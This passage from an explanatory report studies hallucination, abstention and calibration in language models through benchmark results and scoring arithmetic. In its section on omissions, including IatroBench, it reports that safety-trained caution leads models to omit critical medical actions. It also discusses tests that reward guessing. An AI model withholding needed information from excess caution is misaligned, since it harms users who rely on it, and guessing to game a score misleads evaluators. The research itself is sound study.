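3. Have a language model write a claim that fits every answer in the set and none outside it. For the largest US city, a set with Los Angeles and New York but not Chicago might become "a coastal city".
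4. Use questions with known answers to find what share of the 100 samples the set must contain to keep the error rate below a chosen limit with high probability.

The last step uses a statistical test that, unlike the conformal method described earlier for short answers, doesn't require errors to fall steadily as claims get vaguer. Jiang and colleagues needed such a test because the claims a language model writes don't always get consistently broader from one step to the next. One of them checked 53 of the claims by hand and found that 81% of the sampled answers that seemed to fit a claim belonged to its intended set.

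The error rates on new questions stayed within the guarantee. On SimpleQA, the method let the small model Llama 3 8B get a larger share of its answers right than GPT-4o, which scored 38.2%. This comparison favors Llama, because its answers only had to be consistent with the correct one, while GPT-4o had to give the exact answer. A separate measure of the new information in each claim fell steadily as the claims got vaguer.

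The method also beat ordinary abstention by a wide margin on SimpleQA. However, Jiang and colleagues compared the two by treating a given rate of abstention as equivalent to claims that covered the same percentage of the sampled answers. These may not be equally bad for a user. "A coastal city" counts as an answer, but it is hardly more useful than "I don't know" to someone who needs the city's name.

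Sampling 100 answers per question takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also trained Llama 3 8B on about 3,800 examples to rewrite claims directly. When the model rewrote individual claims in biographies, Wikipedia supported a larger share of them. A model can therefore make one doubtful date vaguer while keeping the rest of a long answer specific.

### Whether fewer false claims mean more omissions

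If fewer false claims always meant more omissions, a low rate of false claims would be a warning sign. The clearest evidence of such a trade-off comes from Wu and colleagues, who compared 177 single models and combinations of models. They measured restraint, the share of recommended actions that were appropriate and not merely of uncertain value. Restraint and completeness had a correlation of −0.69. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest restraint of any single model, at 69%, and the lowest completeness, at 28%.

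Models that show more restraint leave out more harmful recommendations, so the trade-off is between omissions and doubtful advice rather than false claims. Overall safety, which counted the harm from both bad advice and omissions, was highest at moderate levels of restraint. Prompting GPT-5 to hold back less made it safer. Gemini 2.5 Flash already held back less than GPT-5, and the same change made it less safe.

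Omissions accounted for half of the harmful errors and 77% of the severe ones. Part of that imbalance comes from the cases, since even when a program chose actions at random, 64% of its severe errors were omissions. A program that never recommended any action caused severe harm in more cases than any of the 31 models.

*IatroBench*, a set of 60 medical scenarios, scores the two kinds of harm separately. Gringras (2026), in *IatroBench*, wrote the scenarios so that the medically correct answer conflicted with the caution that models learn in safety training. These are the average harm scores for six models, where lower is better:

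| Model | Harm from what it said (0–3) | Harm from what it left out (0–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.60 | 2.28 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.16 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.09 | 1.13 |

The last column doesn't rise from top to bottom, as it would if the trade-off were consistent. Llama 4 did badly on both measures. GPT-5.2's omission score would be 0.64 without its empty responses, nearly all of which had hit a length limit. The scores are uncertain because Claude Opus 4.6 assigned them, including its own. In 87% of the cases where it found some harm from omission, a second model acting as judge found none.

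Gringras also presented 22 of the cases twice, once as a patient's question and once as a doctor's. In the eight pairs with a detailed audit, answers to doctors included 82% of the critical actions that safety training tends to discourage, while answers to patients included 69%. Answers to doctors included 73% of the other critical actions, and answers to patients included 71%. The two versions differed in wording and some details, so the user's apparent profession may not explain the whole gap. Still, the models could evidently produce some of the information they left out for patients.

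Comparing different versions of a single system is a more direct test. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 wrote notes from 25 consultation transcripts under each of 18 set-ups. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note for content that the transcript didn't support, and every sentence of the transcript for relevant content missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

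The study found unsupported content in 1.47% of the note sentences and omissions in 3.45% of the transcript sentences. Because transcripts are much longer than notes, each note had on average about 0.4 unsupported sentences and 3.8 omissions. Unsupported sentences were more likely than omissions to be major errors, which could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment (44% against 17%). But omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major unsupported sentences by 286 to 84.

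Most of the changes that Asgari and colleagues report moved both kinds of error in the same direction:

| Change to the set-up | Unsupported sentences in 25 notes | Omissions in 25 notes |
|---|---|---|
| More detailed template and style rules | 4 to 1 (major only) | 138 to 84 |
| Extra step to extract facts before writing | 9 to 54 | 138 to 235 |
| Writing rules added to a structured format | 4 to 3 | 191 to 54 |

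In another comparison, a new style prompt reduced omissions but slightly increased unsupported content, most of it minor. The counts are small, and the team was testing its own product. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026) found that when several AI agents worked on advice for stroke patients, the hallucination rate fell from 33.6% to 20.6% and the omission rate from 38.5% to 24.5%.

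*Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of AI legal research tools, classified 62% of Ask Practical Law AI's responses as incomplete and 20% as accurate, which leaves about 18% with hallucinations. Westlaw's tool gave incomplete responses only 25% of the time but hallucinated in a third of its responses. In some of the incomplete responses, the tool declined to answer. Both products have probably changed since.

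In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight systems that retrieve legal texts before answering. On questions about the EU's data protection law, the system that made the most claims per answer, 17.9, also had the lowest share of unsupported or contradicted claims, 1.5%. Das and colleagues counted claims without checking whether they were the ones the user needed, so that system's answers may not have been the most complete.

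The results also show why longer answers can seem less reliable. GPT-4 made 13.5 claims per answer with one retrieval method and 6.9 with another, and about 3% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted either way. But 31% of the longer answers contained at least one such claim, compared with 20% of the shorter ones. A rule that rejected any answer containing such a claim would favor the shorter answers, even though claims in both groups were about equally reliable.

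Reducing false claims doesn't necessarily increase omissions. A better model, prompt or workflow can reduce both, much as a system that is better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones can give more right answers at the same error rate. A system that is merely more cautious is likely to omit more. Someone who sees only a falling rate of false claims can't tell whether the system has improved in this way or just become more cautious.

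### Confidence in each claim and in what is missing

Researchers can measure and correct calibration claim by claim, much as they do for short questions. They can estimate confidence in a claim by sampling several complete answers and counting how many support it. But claims in the same answer are often wrong together. If a model confuses two people with the same name, most of the biography it writes will be wrong. A thousand claims from 50 biographies therefore provide less evidence about calibration than a thousand separate questions would.

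Claim-level confidence also lets a system remove doubtful claims. Jiang and colleagues describe earlier work by Mohri and Hashimoto that does this with a guarantee on the accuracy of what remains. Suppose an answer has six claims at 95% confidence and four at 60%, all well calibrated. On average, 1.9 of the ten are false. Deleting the four less certain claims reduces that to 0.3 but also removes 2.4 true claims. The user then sees six confident claims and no sign that others were removed.

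Calibration error covers only the claims an answer makes, because an omitted claim has no confidence figure. It left out system B's abstentions in the same way. An answer about a drug could therefore have well-calibrated confidence in every sentence and still omit a fatal interaction.

Fox and colleagues, whose lead author works for an AI evaluation company, found that language models are poor at detecting omissions, which limits the use of a second model to check an answer for what is missing. They made pairs of clinical notes that were identical except that one contained an error, and tested eight ways of having a language model score them against the transcript. The flawed note got the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission, where 50% is chance. In an earlier study that they cite, physicians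 caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness may be specific to language models.

Fox and colleagues suggest that asking a model "Is anything missing?" gives it nothing to check. Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript, then looked for each one in the note. A system with a separate check for each fact caught 25% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7% of the complete notes. A single prompt with the same procedure caught 37% and raised false alarms on 6.2%.

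A system could also state how likely its answer is to be complete. These estimates would be calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers given an 80% chance of being complete contained everything on a reference list. For a clinical note, the transcript limits what could belong on the list. For an open question, such as what to ask a surgeon before an operation, someone first has to decide what a complete answer would include.

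## Scoring a model that guesses against one that abstains

A model that guesses when it is unsure usually gets more questions right than one that abstains, but it also gets more wrong. To judge which did better, someone has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Most tests give both zero points, which treats them as equally bad.

### The error penalty and the threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. L is the error penalty. An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average,

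p − (1 − p) × L.

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is better whenever this is above zero. Rearranging gives

p > L / (1 + L).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t.

| Error penalty (L) | Answer only if the chance of being right is above (t) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

With no penalty for wrong answers, any chance of being right is enough to justify guessing, even a 1-in-365 chance of getting a birthday right. Solving the formula for the penalty gives L = t/(1 − t), so someone who would act on an answer only if it were at least 95% likely to be right is in effect using a penalty of 19.

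The rule helps only if the model's estimate of p is about right. System A states 95% confidence in every answer, so under the rule it should answer every question at any penalty below 19. But only 70% of its answers are correct, so on average they lose points when the penalty is above 2.33.

These are the scores of systems A and B on their 100 questions:

| Error penalty | System A (70 right, 30 wrong) | System B (38 right, 2 wrong, 60 abstentions) |
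|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 38 |
| 1 | 40 | 36 |
| 3 | −20 | 32 |
| 9 | −200 | 20 |

A and B tie when 70 − 30L equals 38 − 2L, at L = 8/7, or about 1.14. The matching threshold is 53%, which is also the share of right answers (32 of 60) among those that A gives and B withholds. These 60 answers raise the score when L is below 8/7 and lower it when L is above. System C marks them as 53% likely to be right, so its user can keep or drop them and match the better of A and B at any penalty.

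### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

When OpenAI announced *Why Language Models Hallucinate* in September 2025, it compared two of its own models on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions described earlier:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model, o4-mini, is two percentage points more accurate than the newer one but gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses L points, the two models tie when 24 − 75L = 22 − 26L, or L = 2/49, about 0.04. So o4-mini scores higher only if one right answer makes up for more than about 25 wrong ones. Because OpenAI rounded the percentages, the true tie could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.06, but the penalty would be very small anywhere in that range.

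At a penalty of 1, o4-mini scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. A model that answered nothing would score 0, higher than both, so a rule that doesn't penalize abstentions can give a useless model the top score. Because fewer than half of the answers it gives are right, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores above 0 only at penalties below about 0.85. This doesn't mean it is worse than useless in general, since SimpleQA is a hard test without web search.

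### When not answering has a cost too

A user who gets no answer has still waited for one and may have to look elsewhere. Suppose each abstention loses c points. Answering is now better if

p > (L − c) / (1 + L).

With an error penalty of 3, adding a penalty of 0.5 for abstaining lowers the confidence threshold for answering from 75% to 62.5%. If the penalty for abstaining is at least as large as the penalty for an error, a model should always answer.

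Penalizing abstention by c also changes the value of L at which two systems tie. System A beats B if L is below (32 + 60c)/28, and o4-mini beats gpt-5-thinking-mini if L is below (2 + 51c)/49.

| Cost of an abstention (c) | A beats B if L is below | o4-mini beats gpt-5-thinking-mini if L is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.14 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 1.36 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 1.68 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 2.21 | 0.56 |

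The OpenAI models score equally when the penalty for a wrong answer stays just above the penalty for an abstention. So o4-mini is the better choice only if a wrong answer is hardly worse than no answer, which is rare when people intend to rely on the answers. The case for A is much stronger, because more than half of the answers B withholds are right. A user who finds abstentions a nuisance may reasonably put up with A's errors.

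The right value of c, the penalty for abstaining, is small if the user can look up the answer in a minute and larger if there is nobody else to ask. This penalty also lowers the score of a model that never answers. With c at 0.25, gpt-5-thinking-mini outscores such a model at wrong-answer penalties up to about 1.3, instead of 0.85 with c at zero.

### The argument that leaderboards reward guessing

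Few published rankings score models this way. In their 2026 paper in *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing partly because the most influential tests reward it. They also prove a lower bound that concerns pretraining, whereas this argument is about why later training hasn't removed the errors.

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, at least one of them has some chance of earning the point, so abstaining is never the best choice.

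Kalai and colleagues then checked how many of ten influential tests work this way. They took most from two popular leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, and added Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. Only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and the credit is small. On its ten-point scale, an unhelpful reply gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors can get 5 or 6.

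Developers use these scores to choose training data, model designs and training methods. A technique that replaces wrong answers with abstentions usually removes a few right ones too, so it lowers accuracy and appears to make the model worse. Kalai and colleagues therefore think another specialized hallucination test would help little while the main tests still reward guessing.

The incentive's existence is hard to dispute, but it is less certain how much of real models' guessing it explains, because the paper doesn't observe developers choosing between methods. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini although it scored below its predecessor on accuracy, so developers clearly consider more than accuracy. The loss of right answers that Yona and colleagues call a "utility tax" may also matter. Better scoring would persuade developers to accept that loss but wouldn't reduce it.

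### Stating the penalty in the question

The *Nature* paper proposes penalizing errors, a practice familiar from school exams, and telling the model about the penalty. The second part is newer, and Kalai and colleagues call it an open rubric. For example, the question might include the rule that a wrong answer loses 3 points, or that "I don't know" earns 75% credit.

These two sentences create the same incentive. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0, subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t turns them into 1, 0 and −L, where L = t/(1 − t). When there is no penalty, the added sentence is an instruction to give a best guess. Evaluators can then compare models at several penalties and see whether each one guesses when wrong answers carry no penalty and refrains from guessing when they do.

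Kalai and colleagues reran the OpenAI comparison and showed how much the added sentence can matter. They tested o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA twice, first with the plain questions and then with a statement that errors carried no penalty.

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | Errors cost nothing | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
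| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini | Errors cost nothing | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini on the plain questions, but GPT-5-mini was more accurate when the instructions made clear that both models should guess. GPT-5-mini had scored lower on the plain questions because it abstained more often, not because it could answer fewer of them correctly.

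In the table, GPT-5-mini gained about 6 right answers per 100 questions and added about 56 wrong ones when it guessed instead of abstaining, so its abstentions had prevented nearly ten errors for each right answer lost. GPT-4o abstained far less selectively on the multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, though the different format makes that comparison rough.

The main experiment tests whether open rubrics would make a method for reducing hallucination look worth adopting. In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Newer models have since replaced all four. The method is a consistency check in which a model answers each question twice and then compares its two answers. If they agree, it gives the first one. Otherwise it abstains.

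Each cell below shows the average score per question without the check, then with it:

| Model | Penalty hidden, L = 0 | Penalty hidden, L = 1 | Penalty stated, L = 0 | Penalty stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
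| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, which the check lowers for every model. GPT-5 lost 7 right answers per 100 questions. The difference between the first two columns is the share of wrong answers, which fell from 44% to 14% for GPT-5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would drop the check, even though it prevented about four errors for each right answer lost.

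With the penalty stated, the check improved every model's score at both penalties, and Kalai and colleagues report the same for penalties of 3 and 9. The small gains at a stated penalty of zero don't show that abstaining helps, because they come from better guessing. A model has no reason to abstain when errors aren't penalized, so in that condition they replaced the check with a step in which the model picks the better of its two answers.

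The second column shows that a penalty of 1 favored the check even when the penalty was not stated to the models, so penalizing errors would alone give developers a reason to adopt the check. Stating the penalty also lets the models adapt to it. Without the check, stating a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

The models nearly always abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B followed stated thresholds only loosely. Stating a penalty in a question tests whether a model can adjust its caution and may encourage developers to train that ability, but it doesn't give the model the ability.

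Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that open rubrics are less realistic than ordinary questions, since users rarely state how sure they want a model to be. A model could therefore learn to abstain only when a question states a penalty and keep guessing otherwise. They suggest that tests with hidden penalties could check whether a model works out how serious an error would be, for example that inventing an elevator's weight limit does more damage than inventing the meaning of an acronym. Such tests would require putting a number on each kind of harm, which they concede is difficult. Their three outcomes also do not include a hedged answer like "I would guess 1994".

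The testing firm Artificial Analysis agrees that scoring should not reward guessing, but would penalize wrong answers in fewer kinds of work. When it launched its own test of factual knowledge in November 2025, Jackson and colleagues wrote that models should never make up facts, but that attempts which might fail are useful in other work, such as coding a new feature. That limit seems sensible, because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works, while a user who receives a false date has no such check.

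A scoring rule that suits one model can make another stop answering, as happened with Granite when Jha and colleagues trained it. It is therefore better to test models at several penalties than at just one.

### How AA-Omniscience scores its answers

The firm's test is AA-Omniscience, whose four possible outcomes served as an example at the start. Jackson and colleagues give models no search tools and instruct them to reply with just the answer, or to make clear that they don't know or that they need more information, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". This instruction falls between a hidden and an open rubric because it tells the models that errors are worse than abstentions, but not by how much.

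The test reports accuracy and two other scores. With c right answers, p partly right ones, i wrong ones and a abstentions, these are:

- Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index, now called the net score, uses an error penalty of 1, so answering raises the expected score only if the answer is more likely right than wrong. A model that followed the instruction by answering only when it was 90% sure would lose points by abstaining too often. Partly right answers and abstentions both score zero.

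Only three of the 36 models in the 2025 paper had an index above zero. The table shows four of the models. The shares of wrong answers are approximate because they are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rates.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Index | Wrong, out of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 48% | 4.8 | 46% |
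| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | just above 0 | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 49% | 81% | about −10 | 56% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | about −6 | 58% |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, but Claude 4.1 Opus came first because it gave fewer wrong answers. Claude 4.5 Haiku had by far the lowest hallucination rate because it abstained on most of the questions it didn't get right. When it did answer, it was wrong at least as often as GPT-5.

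The paper notes that a model that refused every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues consider a gentler penalty of 0.5 for the future. That would also reverse the order of two real models, with GPT-5 scoring about 14 and Haiku about 5. Neither order is correct for every user, because the right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

Two later Claude models score almost the same when each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Fable 5. Accuracy had risen from 65.4% to 67.2%, and the hallucination rate from 63.6% to 72.6%. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones. Fable 5.1 would score higher with no penalty, and Fable 5 would score higher with a penalty of 3.

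A model can abstain more often without becoming less accurate. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and answered at least as many questions correctly. This is an improvement because the newer model withheld or corrected mostly wrong answers.

OpenAI's own figures for the same two models are very different from these. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that the company's launch post first gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2% and later the same day changed it to 2%. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4%. Astra hallucinates less than Sol in both sources, but rates of 2% and 51% for the same model can hardly measure the same thing. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the test and the denominator.

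### Three leading models on version 1.1

In October 2026 the firm replaced the question set with version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy or that the firm had made public, adds new ones and corrects faulty ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Most models score lower on version 1.1, so its results shouldn't be compared with earlier results.

The effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, also affects the results. At maximum effort, Claude Fable 5.2 leads the ranking in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. A small part of this result may come from another Claude model, because the firm tests Fable with a fallback that can pass safety-flagged questions to one. For the original Fable 5, this happened in about 8% of tasks across all the firm's tests (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

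The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable was wrong on about 79 − 67 = 12% of the questions. It abstained or gave a partly right answer on the remaining 9%. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it didn't get right, which is 12/21, or about 57%. Because both published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

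GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate at maximum effort is 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Rounding makes it impossible to tell whether Astra or Fable has the lower rate. But Astra is less accurate than Fable, so its rate applies to more questions. If Astra got 70% of questions right, for example, it would answer about 18% of all questions wrongly, compared with Fable's 12%.

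Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked the model first on AA-Omniscience in late October, before Fable 5.2 overtook it. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was 11% at high effort, a figure also given in Huxiu's Chinese news article *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026). At medium effort it was only 4%. Fable's rate is much higher. At high effort, its accuracy of 77% and net score of 64 again imply a hallucination rate of about 57%.

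Carbon's caution leaves it with fewer right answers. The top three models by net score are all versions of Fable 5.2, and the lowest of them has 64 points. Carbon is outside the top three, so it scores at most 64. With a hallucination rate of 11%, its accuracy can therefore be at most about 68%, which means Fable gets at least nine more questions in 100 right at the same effort setting.

Which model is better again depends on the penalty. At a penalty of 1, Fable is at least as good. At a penalty of 3, Fable's score at high effort would fall to about 38, and Carbon would score higher if its accuracy were above 53%. At a penalty of 9, Fable would score about −40, worse than a model that never answered. These figures assume that the models would give the same answers if they knew about the higher penalty. A model that can adjust its caution should do better.

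### What a hallucination rate of 57% means

Fable's hallucination rate of 57% is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, which are about a fifth of the total. Because the rate leaves out right answers, it is much higher than the share of Fable's answers that are wrong. That share is about 13%, since Fable gave 12 wrong answers for every 79 right ones.

This means a model's hallucination rate can rise even when the model improves. Suppose Fable gave fully right answers to the 9% of questions on which it now abstains or is partly right. Its accuracy would rise to 88% and it would make no new errors, but its hallucination rate would rise to 100%, because every question it didn't get right would be one it answered wrongly.

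The same arithmetic affects the firm's main ranking, the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and "non-hallucination" a weight of 5%, which partly does what Kalai and colleagues want a leaderboard to do. But if non-hallucination is 100% minus the hallucination rate, the improved Fable would gain 0.9 points for accuracy and lose about 2.1 for its hallucination rate, so its index score would fall. The net score would correctly rise, from 67 to 76.

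A model can also have a low rate because it has learned very little. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on version 1.1, at 8%, and is tiny by current standards, with 1.7 billion parameters going by its name. As *Why Language Models Hallucinate* explains, a small model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in Māori, while a model that has learned some has to assess each time whether it has learned enough to answer.

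Nor does the rate measure calibration, although Jackson and colleagues use that word for a model's ability to recognize when it should abstain. The example systems show the difference:

| System | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 30 | 0 | 100% | 0.25 |
| B | 38 | 2 | 60 | 3% | 0 |
| C | 70 | 30 | 0 | 100% | 0.002 |
| D | 70 | 30 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

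Systems A, C and D all have a rate of 100% because they never abstain, although their confidence figures differ greatly in quality. AA-Omniscience can't distinguish them because it collects only answers, without confidence figures. Fable's 57% is therefore compatible with either excellent or very poor calibration.

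## Whether calibration gives a separate reason for trust

The lack of confidence figures in AA-Omniscience would matter little if calibration gave no further reason to trust a model. To see whether it does, we need to distinguish how much people trust a system from how much it deserves to be trusted.

*Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) uses a common definition from research on automation, in which trust is a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could come to harm. Trust differs from reliance, which is a behavior, and from trustworthiness, which is the property of a system that would justify trusting it. *U-Trustworthy Models* (Vashistha and Farahi, 2024) starts from a philosophical account in which trust always has the form "A trusts B to do X", and B must at least be competent at X. A model could therefore be trustworthy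 for quiz questions but not for drug doses.

### The argument and its premises

The case for calibration as a separate ground for trust has four premises:

1. Users decide whether to rely on a model one answer at a time.
2. Average accuracy is the same for every answer, so it can't show which answers are wrong.
3. Confidence that is both calibrated and discriminating shows how likely each answer is to be right.
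4. Users who see such confidence can make better decisions about single answers than users who know only the model's accuracy.

If all four are true, good confidence figures support reliance in a way that accuracy can't.

Average accuracy is a reasonable guide to a decision that covers many answers at once, such as a hospital's purchase of a model that will answer thousands of questions. But even the hospital needs confidence figures if it wants staff to handle the doubtful cases. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026), who works for a legal AI company, tested a similar arrangement on 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The system predicted whether the court had found a violation, decided the cases it was surest of and sent the rest to a lawyer. It was right in 96.8% of the cases it decided, and its unreviewed errors amounted to 0.5% of all cases. These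 figures imply that it decided only about one case in six.

Evaluators can also break accuracy down by topic. Someone who knows that a model is better at geography than at tax can trust its geography answers more without any confidence figure. Calibrated confidence works in much the same way, since 80% of the answers marked 80% are correct. So calibration is less separate from accuracy than the argument suggests. Its advantage is that the model sorts its own answers into groups, which can be much finer than any published breakdown by topic.

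The third premise needs discrimination as well as calibration, because system D is perfectly calibrated but gives every answer the same 70% confidence. The fourth requires users to notice the confidence, interpret it correctly and have a better option than accepting a doubtful answer.

### Whether a good ranking is enough

Vashistha and Farahi argue that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthiness. They call a model "U-trustworthy" for a set of tasks if no other model could lead to better decisions on them, as measured by a utility function that assigns a value to each outcome. For tasks in which the best policy is to act whenever a score exceeds some cutoff, they prove that a model is U-trustworthy if it ranks cases in the order of their true probabilities. The scores can be badly wrong, because the user can move the cutoff to compensate.

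They illustrate this with 400 simulated data sets of 15,000 cases each. A miscalibrated model that ranked the cases correctly led to decisions about as good as those based on the true probabilities. A calibrated model that ranked them less accurately led to consistently worse decisions, although its calibration error, Brier score and accuracy could have made it look more trustworthy. They recommend comparing models by AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination.

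Both the strength and the weakness of this argument appear in two of the earlier invented systems, D and the one that states 99% confidence in its 70 right answers and 90% in its 30 wrong ones. With an error penalty of 3, a user who takes the confidence figures literally should accept answers with stated confidence above 75%.

| System | ECE | AUROC | Score with the 75% cutoff | Score with the best cutoff |
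|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% on right answers, 90% on wrong ones | 0.28 | 1 | −20 | 70 |

The miscalibrated system is far more useful with the best cutoff. But a user who took its figures at face value would do worse than someone who ignored the system.

To find the best cutoff, users need a record of past answers and whether they were right, which many never get. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, note that doctors often don't learn whether a diagnosis was correct, and that financial advisers may wait months or years to learn how an investment turns out. People can adapt when they do get feedback. *Learning to Trust* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants gradually learned to correct for biased AI confidence scores.

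Users also differ in how much a mistake would harm them. With calibrated figures, each user can work out a cutoff based on that harm. With only a ranking, they have to find one by trial and error. A developer could save them this work by recalibrating the scores, but users would then still depend on calibration.

A cutoff learned on one set of cases can also fail on another. In one of Saka's tests, a formula for combining evidence was based on a violation rate of about 90%, as in the training data, but only half of the test cases were violations. The calibration error of Claude Opus 4.8's predictions rose from 0.16 to 0.46, while their AUROC fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. A user with a cutoff of 75% would have been badly misled, even though the scores ranked the cases almost as well as before.

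Vashistha and Farahi are therefore right that an organization with good records can do without calibrated scores, but someone with a single question and no record can't. They also claim that calibration isn't sufficient, which doesn't weaken the argument because the third premise already requires discrimination.

### Reasons for trust that confidence leaves out

In *LLMs Need to Go Beyond Computational Confidence Metrics to Establish Trust*, Murthy and Sanneman (2025) object that confidence scores cover only one dimension of trust, and they call for assessments that start from the user's needs. A system's benevolence and integrity might also count, and the questionnaire that Do and Geyer used includes both alongside ability. A medical chatbot could have excellent calibration and still leak patients' records or steer patients toward its owner's products.

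Defenders of calibration can accept this. Accuracy doesn't protect anyone's records either, but it is still a reason for trust. The objection does count against calling a model trustworthy based on its confidence scores alone.

Calibration may also bear on integrity. Terranova and colleagues cite Yona and colleagues, who argue that users can trust a model with imperfect knowledge if it communicates its uncertainty honestly. A model that sounds certain about everything misleads its users even when most of its answers are right.

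### What readers infer from an answer

Most users see only text, so any internal confidence a model has can reach them only through its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how much of that confidence the wording conveys. Across two experiments, 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer, usually with an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, which are all old models now.

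In the first experiment, participants saw the models' ordinary explanations and generally overestimated how reliable the answers were. The models' internal confidence, read from token probabilities, distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The participants' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the answers.

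The second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants gave lower estimates when an explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They also gave higher estimates to longer explanations, but this extra trust had no basis, because the added text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a bare statement of confidence.

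Steyvers and colleagues then estimated the effect of matching the wording of explanations to the model's internal confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two matched, such as when a low-confidence answer came with an explanation that expressed uncertainty. In these ratings, participants' estimates were better calibrated and distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones better. This was a reanalysis, so no participant used a system whose wording matched its confidence throughout.

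Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' estimates but not the accuracy of their own final answers on the multiple-choice questions. They could recognize more of the doubtful answers but didn't know enough to correct them. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time.

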